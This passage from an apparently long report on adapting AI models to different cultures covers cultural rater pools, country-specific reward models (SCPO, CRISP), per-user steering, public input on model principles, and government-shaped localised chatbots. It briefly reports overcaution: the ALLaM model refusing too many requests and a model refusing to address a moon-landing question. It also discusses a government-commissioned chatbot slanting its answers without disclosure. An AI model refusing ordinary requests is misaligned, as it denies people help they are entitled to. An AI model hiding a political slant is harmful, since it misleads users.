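The models beat this baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets that covers all four quadrants. On D3CODE, they did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse, for quadrants II and IV. Existing rater pools have the fewest people from those two quadrants, so a substitute would be most useful there.

Gemma was not clearly better than the much smaller DeBERTa, but the test included no large model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current models. The target was also noisy, since some of the quadrant verdicts came from only three people.

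Choosing which items people should look at is a less demanding task for a model. The team trained the two small models to distinguish the 485 culturally sensitive comments it had found in D3CODE from 485 that every quadrant had considered safe. On held-out comments, Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67, and only Gemma's improvement over that was statistically significant (p = 0.044).

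That modest score could still save money. Suppose a model finds 72% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of the rest, which would give an F1 of 0.72 on an evenly divided test. In a collection of 10,000 items, 1,000 of them sensitive, it would flag 720 sensitive items and 2,520 others. That is 32% of the collection, close to the 30% in the budget above. A random selection of the same size would catch about 320 sensitive items. The model would still miss 280, and might miss more in practice, because real collections contain many borderline items, which the test left out.

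A developer can estimate the misses by sending a random sample of unflagged items to the other three quadrants. In this example, about 4% of the unflagged items are sensitive, so a sample of 500 would include about 20 of them. Checking the sample would add 4,500 ratings to the 57,000.

An ordinary safety filter is unlikely to do the flagging well, because training on comments that every quadrant considered unsafe did not help the models recognise culturally sensitive ones, although training on culturally sensitive comments did help them recognise the others. The developer therefore needs some labels from all four quadrants before it can reduce the number it collects. The people who supply those early labels have a lasting influence, since later raters will mostly see items that resemble the ones the early raters disagreed about.

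### Reward models for particular countries

If populations want different answers, one reward model can't be ideal for all of them, however broad the rater pool. A developer can instead train one for each country, but most countries have supplied few labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SCPO, that concentrates on the labels where a country departs from the mainstream.

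SCPO starts with a general reward model and a set of answer pairs that people from one country have judged. The first step, filtering, removes most of the pairs on which the general model already agrees with them. At the standard setting, a pair stays only if the general model gives the country's preferred answer less than a 50% chance of winning. The second step, weighting, reduces the influence of the pairs with the largest disagreements:

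$$W = \min\left(e^{(r(y_+) - r(y_-))/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

Here *r* is the general model's score, *y*₊ is the answer that people from the country preferred, and *y*₋ is the one they rejected. The constant β controls how steeply the weight falls. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry rule, with each pair weighted by *W*.

Suppose Filipino raters prefer a religious condolence to a secular one, and β is 1. If the general model scores the secular version half a point higher, the raters' label has a weight of 0.61. If it scores the secular version three points higher, the weight is only 0.05.

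Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a severe one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion. That may be true on average, but a population whose norms are far from the mainstream will also disagree severely, and SCPO discounts its labels the most. The people whose preferences shaped the general model therefore keep a good deal of power over how different a country's model can become.

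The team tested SCPO on PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The table shows how often a reward model that started from a small OpenAssistant model picked the answer that people from each country had preferred.

| Training | Mexico | Average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| General model only | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| All of the country's labels | 60.9% | 62.1% |
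| Filtering without weighting | 52.9% | 46.9% |
| SCPO, standard settings | 67.7% | 62.7% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Mexico gained nearly seven points over ordinary training, the largest gain in the study, but only 2.5 points under the settings that did best on average. Across the seven countries, SCPO gained 0.6 points with standard settings and 1.3 with tuned ones. With a larger starting model, Tülu 3, the best version gained less than 0.2 points, and combining filtering with weighting made the results slightly worse. The team used countries with more than 20 participants and held back about 15% of participants for testing, so some of these figures may depend on a few people.

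Filtering alone did worse on average than random guessing. A model trained only on disagreements apparently learns to contradict the mainstream view even where the country shares it.

SCPO also seemed to do well on GlobalOpinionQA, where average similarity to national opinion across four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. But Australia's score fell slightly, and the team had chosen countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM.

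Oh and colleagues stress that the method needs less training data, since filtering discards between half and two-thirds of it. This saves computing but not raters' time, because raters must judge every pair before it is clear where they disagree with the general model. The PRISM data was in English, so the results may not hold for Mexicans who use a chatbot in Spanish.

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gets around the shortage of raters by starting from written norms. The team gathered 1,629 norms from three existing datasets and used language models to turn them into 4,192 questions about social situations in 19 cultures. Other models wrote answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. The team then trained a reward model on the scores.

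In one test, reward models picked the best of 16 answers to each question. The answers chosen by CRISP's four-billion-parameter version averaged 3.92 on the team's own benchmark, compared with 3.83 for a general reward model with 70 billion parameters and 3.60 for random choice. CRISP also did best on a separate benchmark, CultureForest, where every general reward model did slightly worse than random choice.

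GPT-5.6 Sol scored both the training answers and the team's benchmark, so the first result partly measures how well CRISP learned that model's judgement. On a sample of answers, the model's scores matched people's scores about as closely as people's scores matched each other. This suggests that the model can judge whether an answer fits a listed norm, but it doesn't show whether local people would want the advice. The people who compiled the norms and the company that trained the scoring model gain power that local raters might otherwise have had.

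### Steering by country or by person

In one of CRISP's examples, colleagues in Germany give a departing worker a present. The reward model scores advice to open it in front of everyone higher than advice to thank them and open it later in private. Opening it in front of everyone may well be the German custom, but a German who hates being watched could sensibly wait.

Tuning a model to a country can make its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. A model that always leaves out religion may disappoint many mourners in Manila. One tuned to the local majority would raise average satisfaction, but it might offer Catholic prayers every time to Muslims and atheists, whose wishes their neighbours may already overlook. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their reward model to make assumptions about individuals, and Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities. A model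 should use a user's country only to make a first guess about what they want, and should drop that guess as soon as the user indicates something else.

A model could also rely on information about the person. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) created 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for warm or cold wording. Given a user's profile and two answers, a reward model had to choose the answer the user would prefer. The study tested GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Skywork reward models, all now old.

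With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model was right just under 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. The second figure is high partly because the team kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The gap still suggests that these models had trouble finding the relevant statement in a long profile.

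When a user's values pointed to one answer and their preferred style to the other, the models usually followed the style. A devout mourner might get a warm secular message instead of a plainer one with a prayer. Without a user profile, the models tended to give secular answers.

The model might only need to know whether the bereaved user wants religious comfort. It can ask her, which leaves the decision with her. A stored profile would spare her the question, but Ghate and colleagues say that developers would need her explicit permission and should let her inspect and delete the data. They also warn that the same techniques could push users towards an ideology. In some countries, a leaked profile showing that someone has left the majority religion could put them in danger.

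### Asking the public for principles

Raters influence a model one answer at a time and rarely see what rule their choices add up to. Some projects have asked the public about the rules more directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and geography, except that the team screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderation reduced to 275, and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than the number of judgements in either of the labelling budgets above.

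To choose among the statements, the team sorted participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups. It then multiplied together the estimated probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement needed a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of about 0.72 to qualify. One with 95% support in the first group and 70% in the second would score 0.67 and fail, although a large majority supported it.

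*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, since either group can block a statement. But it protects only people who are numerous enough, and vote distinctively enough, to form their own group. Members of a faith that made up 2% of participants would probably be absorbed into one of the two larger groups.

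The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, using the public's list for one and Anthropic's for the other. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's list emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. It was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

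Yet the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be more impartial than they are. A developer who judged the model by comparing its survey answers with national opinion would have scored it lower for doing what the public asked.

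The two models were otherwise trained identically, so this is good evidence that changing who writes the principles can change a model. The result doesn't show what Filipinos would write, although a developer could repeat the process in Manila. It is also unclear how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle, which *C3AI* (2025) notes researchers had yet to investigate.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that reached more countries. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, and all could read English. About a third lived in the US, leaving an average of 37 in each of the other countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification. OpenAI then had GPT-5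 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of public approval because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec.

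OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some of these for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less likely to adopt proposals that touched the highest-level rules. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

Its reviewers had some good reasons to make the final decision themselves. They considered risks such as mass political manipulation, which someone ranking four answers to one prompt would have little reason to think about. But participants therefore supplied evidence, in Coyne's terms, and had no authority. The American participants in the earlier experiment had more power because a formula selected the principles, although researchers still moderated and reworded the statements.

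*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from OpenAI researchers, pairs contested prompts with explicit rubrics drawn from the crowd. The rubrics make people's reasons easier to examine and could help a developer see why people rejected a condolence.

### Local models and official rules

A country can also adapt an existing model or build its own. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop leading models, but it has an interest in saying so because it offers an alternative to building one. Adapting a model usually means additional post-training, and the adapted model may keep some of the original's values. A model with a local focus can still fit poorly. For example, the Arabic-focused ALLaM refuses too many requests.

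OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The document also sets limits on localisation. No deployment may enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. In products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation may affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires the model to leave something out, the response must indicate to the user what type of information is missing and why.

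Albergotti (2026) reported a harder case in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published the same day as these rules. OpenAI was working with G42 on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The details were not yet settled, but one person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

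As worded, OpenAI's rule about facts covers its own consumer products, so it may not apply to a version built for a government's use. A state's wishes are also poor evidence of its population's norms. Emiratis might support some of the restrictions and reject others, but a developer whose customer is the government need not find out. Telling users about legal restrictions is a safeguard, because people who know that an answer is incomplete can look elsewhere. Users get no such warning when a model's answers favour the government's position without disclosure.

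China regulates the labelling itself. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must also write clear labelling rules, train their raters and check samples of their work. Raters who follow such rules apply official standards along with their own, which gives officials power over norms whatever the raters think. Recruiting more varied raters may therefore change the labels less than it would elsewhere.

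### From the failed test to the remedy

Before paying for any of these remedies, a developer can tell the model in the prompt what local people generally prefer, then repeat the test. If local raters now accept its answers, the model can already write what they want, and the problem is its default behaviour. Changing a written rule may then be enough. If the answers are still poor, the model probably lacks local knowledge, and the developer will need people who have it.

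If a model's candidate answers all express the same values, the developer should use negatively correlated sampling to widen the range of values before asking local people to rate the answers.

| What the test shows | Remedy to try first | How it can fail | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local raters object to answers that outsiders pass | Recruit raters from the missing places and keep their labels separate; use a model to flag items if money is short | Small groups and poor flagging miss harms | Local raters, and whoever decides which objections count |
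| The model refuses requests that local people consider ordinary | Rewrite the rule behind the refusals, with local advice | A looser rule exposes a local minority to harm | The authors of the rule |
| Answers are safe and polite but unhelpful, and barely change between countries | Offer varied answers for local people to rate, then train a local reward model | The model learns the majority's taste and ignores everyone else | Local raters, within limits set by the general model |
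| The model follows a national stereotype or overrides the user | Give less weight to the country and more to what the user says; ask if unsure | Stored profiles expose private beliefs | The user |
| People reject the principle behind the answers | Let a representative group propose and vote on principles | Small minorities lose the vote, or the company sets the result aside | Participants, if the company agrees to be bound |
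| The law forbids an acceptable answer | Tell the user what type of information is missing and why | The state also demands a political slant that users can't see | The state |
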